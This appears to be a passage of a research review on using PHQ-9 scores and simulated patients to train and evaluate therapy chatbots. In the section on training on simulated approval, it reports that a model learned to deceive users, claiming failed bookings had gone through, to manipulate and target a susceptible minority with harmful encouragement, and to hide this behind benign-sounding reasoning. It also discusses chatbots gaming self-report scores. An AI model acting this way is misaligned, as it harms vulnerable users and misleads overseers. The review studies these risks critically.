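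The raw scores give a clearer estimate of P, the extra gain that appears only with simulated patients. Gemini's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.21 when psychiatrists played the patients and by 0.34, about 60% more, when a model did. The two settings also used different software interfaces, so the simulated patients may not account for all of the difference. A larger set of 127 simulated interviews also showed signs of a judge effect, since the overall reward rose by 0.27 when Gemini was the judge and by 0.17 when the judge was an OpenAI model that had played no part in training.

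Simulation correctly identified the better model, both overall and in every clinical category. But across the 60 scenarios, the gains in simulation had a correlation of only 0.09 with the gains psychiatrists saw, so simulation could not show where the training had helped most. A developer could use such a simulator to choose between two versions of a chatbot, but not to predict how much better the chosen version would be or which patients would benefit.

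The trained model also behaved differently with people, taking a median of 60 turns per interview with psychiatrists playing patients, compared with 16 with simulated patients. Training had penalised interviews of 30 turns or more. The untrained model took eight turns with both groups. The long interviews may have helped the psychiatrists guess which model they were talking to. On a standard patient questionnaire, they rated the trained model 3.01 out of 5 and the untrained model 2.79, a difference that could be due to chance. On a separate checklist, however, they reported more patient-centred behaviour from the trained model, 82% compared with 65%.

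Psychiatrists acting as patients may describe an illness in a more orderly way than real patients do, and because they weren't ill, their recovery couldn't be measured. The study therefore shows that skills learned in simulation can carry over to conversations with people, but not that patients would benefit. The trained model also still made serious mistakes, failing to recommend urgent enough care in 12.9% of 256 simulated cases designed to provoke errors, compared with 30.5% for the untrained model.

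TherapyGym has no comparable test with people. If using simulated patients inflated its results in the same proportion, the clinician-rated gain of 0.42 would shrink to about 0.26. This estimate is only illustrative, because the two projects used different models, scales and kinds of conversation.

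## Training and testing on simulated users' answers

TherapyGym's simulated patients talked but never rated their own symptoms. Other projects also have simulated patients fill in a questionnaire, which gives a developer PHQ-9 scores within minutes and puts nobody at risk. In *EmoAgent*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) took this approach to test chatbots that play fictional characters, then used the scores to improve a safeguard.

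### EmoAgent's before-and-after scores

OpenAI's GPT-4o played nine simulated users, three each with depression, delusions and psychosis. Each followed a written profile of a patient's beliefs and coping habits. They talked to four popular characters on Character.AI, including a possessive demon and a domineering chief executive called Alex Volkov. The characters used two of the platform's conversational styles, the quick and witty "Meow" and the more strategic "Roar". Each user had eight ten-round conversations with each character in each style, while another model steered the conversations towards new and sometimes ethically sensitive topics.

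The users with depression completed the PHQ-9 before and after each conversation. The others completed a delusions inventory or the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), a psychosis scale that clinicians normally fill in and that Qiu and colleagues adapted for self-report. Each figure below is the share of 96 conversations after which the score had risen.

| Scale | "Meow" style | "Roar" style |
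|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 34.4% | 44.8% |
| Delusions inventory | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| PANSS (psychosis) | 47.9% | 39.6% |

The abstract reports deterioration in "more than 34.4%" of simulations, the lowest of these six averages. Other researchers now cite this figure as a general rate of harm. For example, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* that 34.4% of interactions led to "measurable psychological deterioration". In their own table of evaluation methods, they warn that a before-and-after change in PHQ-9 scores cannot be attributed to the AI, because people also recover naturally.

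A simulated user does not recover naturally, but its score can still change for reasons unrelated to the character. Qiu and colleagues counted any rise in the score, even one point, as deterioration and did not report a comparison with a neutral conversation.

The timing of the second test is also odd, because the PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, which a ten-round chat can hardly change. A person who retook it half an hour later should give nearly the same answers, unless the chat changed how they remembered those weeks. GPT-4o received the transcript as a key input to the second test, so a higher score may be its prediction of how such a patient would feel after the conversation. The prediction could be good, but nobody has checked it against patients.

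### A safeguard tuned on the score

The safeguard, EmoGuard, sits between the user and the character. After every three turns, separate modules examine the user's emotions, errors in the user's thinking and the direction of the conversation. A fourth module combines their findings into advice for the character.

After a full set of conversations, the system picks out those in which the PHQ-9 score rose by at least three points. A language model acting as a psychologist reads them and identifies likely causes of the increase, and the system adds these lessons to the modules' written instructions. The process ends after two rounds, or sooner if no conversation meets that threshold.

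The PHQ-9 is an optimisation target here because its scores determine which examples are used, when the rewriting stops and whether it succeeded. No model's weights change, so this is not reinforcement learning on the PHQ-9, and two rounds of rewriting apply far less optimisation pressure than the thousands of conversations in TherapyGym's training.

Qiu and colleagues tested the safeguard on two risky combinations. Rises of five points or more in PHQ-9 score fell from 9.4% of cases to none with Alex in the Roar style, and from 4.2% to none with the demon in the Meow style. The safeguard's original instructions achieved this before any PHQ-9 feedback. Rises of more than three points still occurred in 8.3% of cases with Alex, and one round of feedback removed them. Tuning on the score therefore produced only a small part of the measured benefit. The starting rates are puzzling because they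 are lower than the 29.2% and 8.3% that the first experiment found for the same combinations.

More tuning of this kind could do harm in a therapy chatbot. Suhas and colleagues gave four models 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a trauma treatment in which patients deliberately relive a memory. The models tended to calm patients who should have stayed with the memory. At the highest severity, a panel of language-model judges rated the therapeutic appropriateness of three of the four models at 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1. A patient halfway through such a session may well feel worse, so a safeguard that treats every immediate rise in distress as harm would learn to interrupt the treatment. EmoGuard's characters were not providing therapy, so this problem did not arise there.

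### What a PHQ-9 score means when a language model answers

The original validation study compared patients' scores with a professional's diagnosis. A simulated patient's answers come from the severity written into its profile and a model's prediction of what such a person would tick, and there is no depression for an interviewer to find. A real patient and a simulated one can have the same total score, but the study's evidence that the score indicates depression applies only to the real patient.

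Researchers could test part of this by treating humans and simulated patients as two groups in an invariance test. EmoAgent interprets changes in scores, so it would also have to show that the chatbots that raise simulated patients' scores most are the ones that raise real people's scores most. Qiu and colleagues report neither test.

A study by Villarreal-Zegarra and Bellido-Boza found good factor fit and high internal consistency in synthetic PHQ-9 data. But a language model trained on a great deal of text about depression can reproduce which symptoms occur together without being able to predict how a particular person would react to a particular conversation.

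*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026), the largest audit so far, found that convincing simulated individuals can add up to an implausible population. Keough asked four inexpensive models to answer the PHQ-8 as people from 120 demographic groups, with instructions to give statistically likely answers, and compared the 28,800 responses with a large American health survey. Among the simulated patients with raised scores, 97.3% met a diagnostic rule that requires low mood or loss of interest, but the overall distribution was badly wrong. The comparison leaves out transgender personas because the survey has no benchmark for them.

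| PHQ-8 total | American adults | Simulated adults |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 77.1% | 26.5% |
| 5–9 | 15.4% | 55.3% |
| 10 or more | 7.5% | 18.2% |
| 20 or more (included above) | 0.6% | 0% |

Average scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that Keough could check. Real differences between groups also disappeared. Black adults average 0.33 points more than White adults in the survey, but simulated Black adults averaged 0.13 points less than simulated White adults, a gap indistinguishable from zero. Correlations between symptoms varied with income and gender identity, so subtracting a fixed number of points from each group would not correct the data.

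Some of the excess comes from comparing the simulated patients with the general public, because the prompts described a screening assessment and people who attend one tend to score higher. Keough estimates that about half of the excess remains when the comparison is with primary care patients. His models also had only a demographic sketch, while EmoAgent's had case histories. The audit is therefore strong evidence against using simulated patients to estimate prevalence, but weaker evidence against using the same simulated patient to compare two chatbots.

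Keough found that when a model answered the same prompt twice, the severity category changed about a third of the time, and the totals differed by 1.7 to 1.8 points on average. If those differences are roughly normal, the second score would be higher than the first about 41% of the time, even with no conversation in between. In EmoAgent, PHQ-9 scores rose after a conversation at rates of 34.4% and 44.8%, which are on either side of that figure.

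Qiu and colleagues used a setting that suppresses most random variation in the test answers, so chance may explain much less of their result than this suggests. Chance also cannot explain the extreme cases. Random variation of that size would produce a rise of five points about 2% of the time, compared with 10.4% in the Roar style, and the score rose after all 24 conversations with Alex in that style. Something in those conversations changed the model's answers, but the 34.4% cannot be interpreted without a control conversation.

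### The practical case for simulation

Developers still need a way to find dangerous behaviour before real users encounter it. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* that harm in therapy often builds up over several sessions, while most safety tests examine single replies. They ran 369 sessions between six AI therapists and 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder. Each patient had ten numerical states, such as hopelessness, which a model updated after every message. Between sessions, the model also wrote an account of the patient's week and determined whether the patient had relapsed, dropped out or attempted suicide.

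Steenstra and colleagues argue that human experts who pretend to be patients cannot reveal this kind of harm, because the conversation does not really affect them. It does not affect a language model either; the simulation calculates an effect from its assumptions about how patients respond, so it can reveal a harm only if those assumptions allow for it.

Steenstra and colleagues had their simulated patients complete a questionnaire on recovery from addiction before each session, and say that the PHQ-9 could replace it for depression. To validate the patients, they compared the traits they had assigned with the patients' answers on standard questionnaires, and found a rank correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness. This confirms that the model can express an assigned state as questionnaire answers, but not that the state changes as a person's would. Nine evaluators with experience or knowledge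 of treating addiction rated the patients' realism at 3.77 out of 5. Steenstra and colleagues acknowledge that how well simulated patients' answers reflect human psychology is still debated.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a testing system that avoids this problem by rating the chatbot instead of asking the simulated user how depressed it is. Its 30 user profiles combine five vulnerabilities, such as mania and depression, with six aims, such as seeking permission for something risky. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. A judge model scored the chatbots' replies on 13 kinds of risk.

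Those scores concern visible behaviour, so clinicians could check them. Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians, though neither figure is high. The clinicians found 80% of the exchanges at least broadly plausible and only 1% clearly artificial. Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested the chatbots with simulated users who had no mental health vulnerability, a comparison that EmoAgent lacks, and the chatbots behaved significantly better with them. Concerning behaviour was most severe when the simulated user had mania or psychosis, and it increased as conversations went on.

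The simulated users were told to provoke a failure, and a conversation could end as soon as one occurred, so the results do not show how often ordinary users meet such behaviour. "Clinically validated" here means that clinicians broadly agreed with the judge about which replies were worrying, not that the replies made anyone ill. These tests may still be enough for finding bad replies and comparing versions. In Google DeepMind's psychiatric interview study, simulation identified the better model even though it exaggerated the improvement.

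### Training on simulated approval

No comparable experiment seems to have trained a model's weights on simulated PHQ-9 answers. The closest experiment used simulated approval instead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and gave each reply the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the cycle repeated with new conversations.

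Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds in all four settings that Williams and colleagues tried. As a therapist, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. As a booking assistant, it claimed that failed bookings had gone through, because users could not see the error. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the dangers. In political conversations, it agreed with extreme views. Larger Gemma 2 models from Google, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

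The researchers had designed the simulated users to reward these replies, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would. They therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% of users would approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to harmfully encourage those users and to behave properly with the rest. It could recognise them from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but it still learned to target them when the notes left out that description.

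An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 80% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible users approve of good advice, while 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible users approve of harmful encouragement.

| Behaviour | Average approval when 2% are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Good advice to everyone | 79.0% |
| Harmful encouragement to everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement to susceptible users only | 80.2% |

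Targeting scores highest however small the susceptible group is, provided the model can identify its members and training can detect the gain.

The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but the booking assistant switched from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of booking, which is harder to notice. On standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original.

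The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's well-being, so a developer who checked it for concern about well-being could have missed the harm. For one simulated user who was tempted to take methamphetamine to keep his job, the model planned to present the drug as necessary and avoid mentioning the risks. When the researchers changed only his personality traits, it planned to warn him about relapse.

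### What studies of real users have added

Williams and colleagues did not test with real users, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

Later evidence comes from ordinary chatbot use. *When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026), a viewpoint article in JMIR Mental Health, summarises an analysis in which researchers searched about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs up more often than the baseline. People who leave feedback are not typical users, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had been misled, but the result supports the assumption that some people approve of replies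 that may be bad for them.

Tahseen also describes how OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after changes to training and feedback had made the model sycophantic. In a 2026 Science article, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users more often than other people did. Sycophantic replies left users more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility. The most striking result of the 2024 experiment was that a model learned to pick out a susceptible minority of users, and none of this work shows a model learning to do so with real people.

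### From approval to symptom scores

The result would extend to the PHQ-9 only if an assistant could change people's answers without changing their depression, and if training taught it to do this more easily than to give real help. The evidence on the word "bothered" and on the tendency of first reports to run high makes the first condition plausible, though nobody knows how much a chatbot could change answers this way. On the second condition, the PHQ-9 has an advantage over approval because real recovery also lowers the score, so some of the training pressure would favour good advice. In the therapy experiment, by contrast, susceptible users rewarded the replies that harmed them.

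The delay before each PHQ-9 score should also make manipulation harder to learn, because any effect on the answers has to last until the user fills in the form. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps and found it too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training over one or two. Rewarding scores predicted from the conversation would remove this protection.

The assistant would also have to recognise which users' answers it could shift. It might be able to do this using months of conversation and a memory of each user. If it lowered the scores of 2% of users by five points without helping them, the average across all users would fall by 0.1 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

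Researchers could give each simulated user a hidden level of depression and a separate habit of answering the questionnaire, with fixed rules for how conversation changes each. After training an assistant on the resulting scores, they could check which of the two it had changed. This would show whether an assistant learns to improve scores by changing how users answer, without reducing their depression, when the rules make that possible. Only a study of people could show whether conversation can change real users' answers in this way.

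### Self-reports that nobody checks

Tahseen, a psychiatrist, argues that when developers train AI on what users say about themselves, they treat it as fact. In psychiatry, "collusion" means accepting a patient's unreliable account without checking it. Patients may play down symptoms to avoid compulsory detention, or exaggerate them to get a controlled drug. Clinicians compare such accounts with what they observe, what relatives report and how the illness usually develops.

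Tahseen says AI systems collude with a user when nobody has assessed how reliable the user's account is, nothing corroborates it, and training rewards agreement with it. She thinks this happens routinely in preference data, the judgements of replies that developers use in training. A user with a persecutory delusion may prefer the reply that confirms it, and training on that preference would make such replies more common. She proposes that clinicians help write rules for when annotators should prefer a reply that challenges the user, and that developers publish how consistently annotators apply them. She presents no experiment and says it is still an open question whether involving clinicians would make models safer.

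A PHQ-9 score is also uncorroborated self-report, but rewarding a low score does not always reward agreement. If a depressed woman says she is worthless, a chatbot that agrees will probably raise her score and lose reward. The risk of rewarding agreement is greater when a user's account is too favourable. A man who is becoming manic may sleep three hours a night, feel wonderful and score close to zero, because the PHQ-9 has no item for elevated mood. A chatbot trained to keep scores low would gain no reward by questioning his account and might learn to encourage him.

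## Chatbot trials that use the PHQ-9 as the outcome

Ash, the chatbot whose conversations Tieleman and colleagues used to predict PHQ-9 scores, is among the few products that come close to using a clinical questionnaire as a training target. Its maker, Slingshot AI, trains it with reinforcement learning on signals from real conversations and has published its users' PHQ-9 scores. If those scores were part of the reward, Ash would be a direct test of what happens when a developer optimises a chatbot against the PHQ-9.

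### What goes into Ash's reward

The fullest public account of Ash's training is *Training Ash, Slingshot AI's foundation LLM for psychology*, a promotional article by Nebius, which supplies Slingshot's computing power. Slingshot gives the most weight to a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons by clinical experts. It combines this with signals from users, including their ratings, return visits and cues in their language, and with scores from a general-purpose language model.

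Slingshot's research papers are less specific. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions clinicians' annotations and human feedback on Ash's replies. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) says that tools of this kind learn from signals "focused on health improvement and clinical appropriateness". That phrase could cover a questionnaire score, but none of the three accounts says that the PHQ-9 is part of the reward. On the public evidence, Slingshot trains Ash on expert judgement and user behaviour, and uses the PHQ-9 to evaluate it.

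The PHQ-9 could still influence Ash indirectly if staff consult the scores when deciding which changes to keep. Hull and colleagues took their data from the company's ongoing quality assurance, but no published account describes staff using the scores this way.

### The fall in Ash users' scores

Hull and colleagues recruited American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and followed 299 who had scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 anxiety scale. The study had no comparison group.

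| Time | People who answered | Average PHQ-9 | Fall since the start (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 299 | 15.45 | |
| 6 weeks | 217 | 10.78 | 0.80 |
| 10 weeks | 159 | 10.21 | 0.93 |
| 6 months | 197 | 9.78 | 0.86 |
| 12 months | 185 | 9.41 | 0.98 |

The average PHQ-9 score fell by 4.7 points in six weeks, slightly less than the usual threshold for reliable change in one person. Individual results varied widely, and the researchers classed 57% of participants as non-responders. Nebius advertises that 76% of users in a 10-week trial reported decreased symptoms of depression. As worded, that figure would include anyone whose score fell by a single point.

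Some of the fall would probably have happened without Ash. People had to score high to enter, so regression to the mean would lower their later scores. A group that starts at 15.45 would average 13.2 the next time, a fall of 2.2 points, under the invented figures used earlier for the English service (a population average of 8 and a correlation of 0.7 between occasions). The tendency for people to report worse symptoms the first time they are asked might add another 0.65 points to the fall. Together, the two effects would explain about 60% of the six-week fall, although the true share could be much smaller or larger.

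The timing fits this explanation. In the researchers' statistical model, scores fell by 2.8 points more in the first two weeks than in the next two, so most of the six-week improvement came in the first two weeks. But a chatbot that helps people quickly would also produce this pattern.

Other treatment may also have contributed, since 24% of participants were in psychotherapy and 37% were taking psychiatric medication. People who did badly may have stopped answering. The analysis included only people with at least one follow-up score, and 82 of the 299 had no score at six weeks. Hull and colleagues found that recorded characteristics, such as age and earlier scores, did not predict who went missing, but this cannot show how the missing people felt. The app presented the questionnaires as part of the Ash experience, to support reflection and track progress, so users who had grown fond of Ash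 were reporting their progress within the same app.

Hull and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate Ash's effect from natural recovery or placebo. They argue that the improvement exceeds the usual placebo effect of digital treatments, which they put at 0.28 standard deviations. But people enter different studies in different ways, so a figure from other studies is a poor substitute for a control group. In Geschwind and colleagues' experiment, patients waiting for treatment improved by 1.13 standard deviations on a different depression scale in nine weeks, more than Ash's users did in ten weeks.

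A comparison with a much less developed chatbot also suggests caution. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger (2026) tested an early prototype from the company Spring Health on 125 people, who were paid to use it for two weeks. PHQ-8 scores fell by 0.32 standard deviations on average, but the statistical model predicted a fall of 0.84 for somebody who started at 15. Ash users with a similar starting point had about the same fall in six weeks. The typical participant used the prototype for less than two and a half hours. Either both chatbots work remarkably well for people with more symptoms, or people who start at 15 tend to score lower next time whatever they use. Graupensperger called the results exploratory and not evidence of efficacy.

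The Ash study is also relevant to using return visits as a reward. Its abstract links greater engagement to better outcomes, but the full results are mixed. Among non-responders, a fortnight with use one standard deviation higher was associated with a PHQ-9 change that was 0.8 points worse. The change was about 0.5 points better in the improving group and about 2 points better in the small group of rapid improvers. People may talk to Ash more when they feel bad, so heavier use did not necessarily harm anyone. Still, for more than half of these users, rewarding engagement would not have favoured lower PHQ-9 scores.

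Three of the paper's five authors have worked for Slingshot, one holds advisor shares in it, and one has received a research grant from it.

### A check for inflated self-perception

Van Swearingen and colleagues measured an unwanted effect that a flattering chatbot might cause, which few studies in this field do. They asked 1,284 new Ash users how far they agreed with the statement "I have special abilities that others do not", from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("completely"). The average was 2.19 at the start and 2.18 four weeks later. Over the same period, users reported better sleep, relationships and life satisfaction, with gains of 0.20 to 0.26 standard deviations. They also left home on 5.1 days a week, up from 4.8.

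If Ash had made people more inclined to agree with anything positive about themselves, their agreement with this statement should have risen too. The result is therefore evidence against such a general effect, but only mild evidence, because the check is a single item and users could answer the first questionnaire up to a week after their first session, when any early flattery would already have affected their answers.

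An average can also miss harm to a few people. If one user in a hundred rose by two points and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 0.02, well within the study's margin of error. This is a concern because, in the experiment with simulated users, a model learned to target 2% of them. Everyone in the Ash analysis had chosen to keep answering, and they were heavy users, active on nearly 18 of the 28 days. Like the PHQ-9 study, the analysis had no control group, so it can't show what caused the gains.

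### Therabot and the waiting list

Dartmouth's Therabot was the first generative therapy chatbot to be tested in a clinical trial, according to the university's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* that 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder either received Therabot or joined a waiting list. Symptoms of all three conditions improved more with Therabot. In the depression group, PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.1 points over four weeks with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. Because scores also fell on the waiting list, a trial without a control group would have overestimated Therabot's effect.

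Random assignment removes regression to the mean from the comparison, because it affects both groups equally, but it doesn't remove the effect of people knowing which group they are in. People who receive a new chatbot expect to feel better, and some will want to report that it worked. People on a waiting list know they have received nothing yet. They may feel disappointed, put off other steps until their turn comes, or keep describing their symptoms as serious because they still want the treatment. All of this widens the gap between the groups on a self-report scale like the PHQ-9.

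Suppose PHQ-9 scores would fall by 2 points without treatment, and a chatbot's therapeutic content lowers them by 1 more. Hope and attention lower the chatbot group's scores by another point, and disappointment raises the waiting group's scores by half a point. Scores then fall by 4 points in the chatbot group and 1.5 in the waiting group, so the estimated effect is 2.5 points, though the therapeutic content contributed only 1. If the control group had instead used a chatbot that provided the same hope and attention but no therapy, its scores would have fallen by 3 points, and the estimated effect would have been the correct 1 point.

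Part of the effect of hope may be a real reduction in depression, but any credible product could give people hope. The Therabot group also received daily prompts, which are a form of attention. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that the researchers credited Therabot's success to its basis in proven therapies, its constant availability and its natural, personalised conversation. These are reasonable guesses, but comparing Therabot users with people who received nothing cannot test any of them.

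### Trials that gave the control group something

*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial of a maternal health chatbot that enrolled 400 people from ethnic minorities in the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. The control group received a children's book every month instead of the chatbot. After 12 months, PHQ-9 scores were 0.23 points lower in the chatbot group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.05 points lower to 0.59 higher. Anxiety scores did not differ either.

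The interval makes an average benefit of much more than one point unlikely. This does not refute the Therabot result, because this trial did not select participants for depression, so many probably had little room to improve. It also tested access to a health chatbot rather than a course of therapy. Participants who used the chatbot more slept longer but were more anxious, and it is not known whether the anxiety led to the heavier use or resulted from it.

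A trial from the UK AI Security Institute matched the two groups' experience more closely, because everyone talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to ask for advice about their health, career or relationships, or to chat about their hobbies. About 95% came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had asked for advice, 75.6% said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies.

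A single conversation with members of the general public is weak evidence about the effects of months of therapy, but the study shows why the timing of measurement matters. Immediately after the conversation, the people who had discussed their problems reported lower well-being than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Rewarding a model for well-being scores at the end of each chat would have trained it to avoid people's problems. The results also give reason for caution about self-reports of behaviour, since 59.5% of the hobby group said that they too had followed the chatbot's advice.

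### What the trials show when pooled

Two meta-analyses from 2026 combine the randomised evidence, and neither finds a clear effect on depression. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, pools 11 trials that all used the PHQ-9, with 2,220 participants in total. Chatbot users ended with scores 0.46 standard deviations lower than controls, with a confidence interval from 1.02 lower to 0.10 higher. The article correctly describes this result as not significant, but it prints a p-value of .01, when the interval implies about .10.

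Results also varied widely around the average. The researchers estimated that the true effect in a new setting could lie anywhere from 1.50 standard deviations in the chatbot's favour to 0.58 against it. The analysis used an effect of 3.30 standard deviations for one early trial of the chatbot Woebot. If PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of 5, Woebot's users would have finished more than 16 points below the control group on a 27-point scale. That is so implausible that an error in extracting the data seems likely. Without this trial, the results varied less and still favoured chatbots on average. None of the 11 trials tested Therabot, and most tested older kinds of chatbot.

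*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative chatbots. The pooled effect on depression was 0.21 standard deviations, or about one PHQ-9 point if the standard deviation is 5. The interval ran from 0.02 to 0.41, but it widened to include zero under a stricter method that allows for how much the trials disagree. The reviewers judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. Negative feelings improved, but positive feelings did not improve significantly, which suggests that the same products may not raise WEMWBS scores.

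The pooled 0.21 is not directly comparable with Ash's 0.80, which still includes any change that a control group would have shown, so the same chatbot could produce both figures.

### Two depression scales with different results

All these comparisons depend on the PHQ-9 or a similar self-report. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues added another measure of depression, the Overall Depression Severity and Impairment Scale (ODSIS), a 0-to-20 scale of how severe a person's depression is and how much it interferes with their life.

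The trial had 147 participants who were not in psychiatric treatment. For three weeks, 44 used ChatMind, an app that offers structured, solution-focused therapy; 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them; and 43 only completed the questionnaires. The table gives each chatbot's effect compared with the questionnaires-only group, in standard deviations with 95% confidence intervals. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms, except in the last row, where positive numbers mean better well-being.

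| Measure | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression) | −0.47 (−0.84 to −0.11) | −0.44 (−0.82 to −0.06) |
| ODSIS (depression) | −0.25 (−0.66 to 0.15) | −0.12 (−0.50 to 0.26) |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | −0.37 (−0.83 to 0.08) | −0.27 (−0.70 to 0.16) |
| WHO-5 (well-being) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) |

The positive result came only from the PHQ-9, and it was barely significant. ChatMind's effect of 2.67 points had a p-value of .046 after correction for eight tests, but the tests were one-tailed, so they could detect only improvement. A two-tailed test with the same correction would give about .09. The researchers did not correct the ChatGPT result, because they had not planned that comparison. ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT on any measure.

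About a quarter of ChatMind's advantage came from a 0.64-point rise in the control group's PHQ-9 scores. The rise could be due to chance, but participants knew which group they were in, and the only incentive for taking part was access to ChatMind. The control group received that access at the end, so it was in effect a waiting list. The researchers also recruited some participants through an app owned by ChatMind's parent company, and participants viewed AI favourably from the start.

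Low statistical power could explain why the two depression scales disagree. Both ODSIS intervals include the effect found on the PHQ-9, so the chatbots may have had the same effect on both scales. The right question is whether the gap between the effects is larger than chance would produce. If the two estimates have standard errors s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of r, the standard error of the gap is

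√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.2. If r is 0.7, which is a guess, the standard error of the gap is about 0.15. ChatMind's gap of 0.22 is then well within what chance could produce, and ChatGPT's gap of 0.32 is borderline. The two gaps are not independent, because both rely on the same 43 controls. Kuta and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could run the test properly.

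Missing answers add to the uncertainty. The article reports that 60 to 65% of each group completed the final survey, but its participant table lists 66% of the ChatMind group and 44% of controls as dropouts.

The results may also differ because the two questionnaires cover different things. Better sleep would lower the PHQ-9 total even if depression interfered with work and friendships as much as before. Kuta and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, suggesting that chatbots may affect symptom severity more than daily functioning. Scores for individual items would help to check this. People with mild symptoms may also have started with such low ODSIS scores that those scores could hardly fall.

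The remaining possibility is score inflation on the PHQ-9. Neither chatbot is known to have been optimised against the PHQ-9, so the cause would have to be something like expectation or a change in how participants read the questions. Expectation should affect both scales, though, because the same people filled in both and knew whether they had used a chatbot. Expectation could explain the disagreement only if PHQ-9 answers are easier to sway than ODSIS answers, and nobody has shown that they are. Because expectation could inflate both scores, agreement between the scales would not have ruled out inflation.

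The trial, with 147 people over three weeks, was too small and short to show which of these explanations is right. But the choice of scale clearly mattered, because if the researchers had used only the ODSIS, they would have reported no significant effect on depression. Huang and colleagues included only trials with PHQ-9 results in their meta-analysis, so a trial like this one would have contributed its PHQ-9 result of 0.47 rather than its ODSIS result of 0.25.

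## Evaluation designs that keep a scale valid

The ChatMind trial used two depression scales that gave different results, and it was too small to show whether the difference was real. Even a larger trial could not have shown whether the PHQ-9 exaggerated the benefit or the app had helped with some symptoms more than others. Researchers have to plan for that question before a trial starts, and no single design is enough to answer it.

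### Why effects are larger on measures close to the treatment

Education researchers have studied this problem most. Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome Measure Used*, cite two meta-analyses of school programmes, one in mathematics and one in science. Effects were 0.30 and 0.27 standard deviations larger, respectively, when researchers had written the test than when they had used an independent one. No other feature of the studies' methods mattered as much, not even whether they were randomised. Differences between studies cannot be the whole explanation, because Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, cite an analysis that found a difference of 0.24 to 0.32 within the same study.

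When researchers write their own test to evaluate a teaching programme, the test tends to cover exactly what the programme taught, and it may repeat material that only the treated pupils saw. A company that tunes a chatbot against the PHQ-9 produces the same close match by fitting the treatment to the test, even though the PHQ-9's developers had no chatbot in mind.

If a programme makes pupils better readers, they should improve on every reading question, roughly in proportion to how strongly the question reflects reading ability. A gain concentrated in a few questions may disappear on another test. Halpin and Gilbert looked for such gains in 34 datasets from 22 randomised trials. Allowing for them reduced the extra gain seen on researchers' own tests from 0.30 to 0.15. A poster by Halpin, *How Sensitive Are Treatment Effects to the Specific Outcome Measure Used?*, reports that they explain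 68% of the extra gain. Gilbert and Soland used a different method on 54 outcomes and explained only about 15%, so the true share is uncertain.

Gilbert and Soland also describe a vocabulary trial in which the effect on one word, "settle", was more than three standard deviations, compared with an average of about 0.5. The programme reportedly had not taught that word directly, so researchers cannot always predict which items will show unusual effects.

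### A withheld second scale

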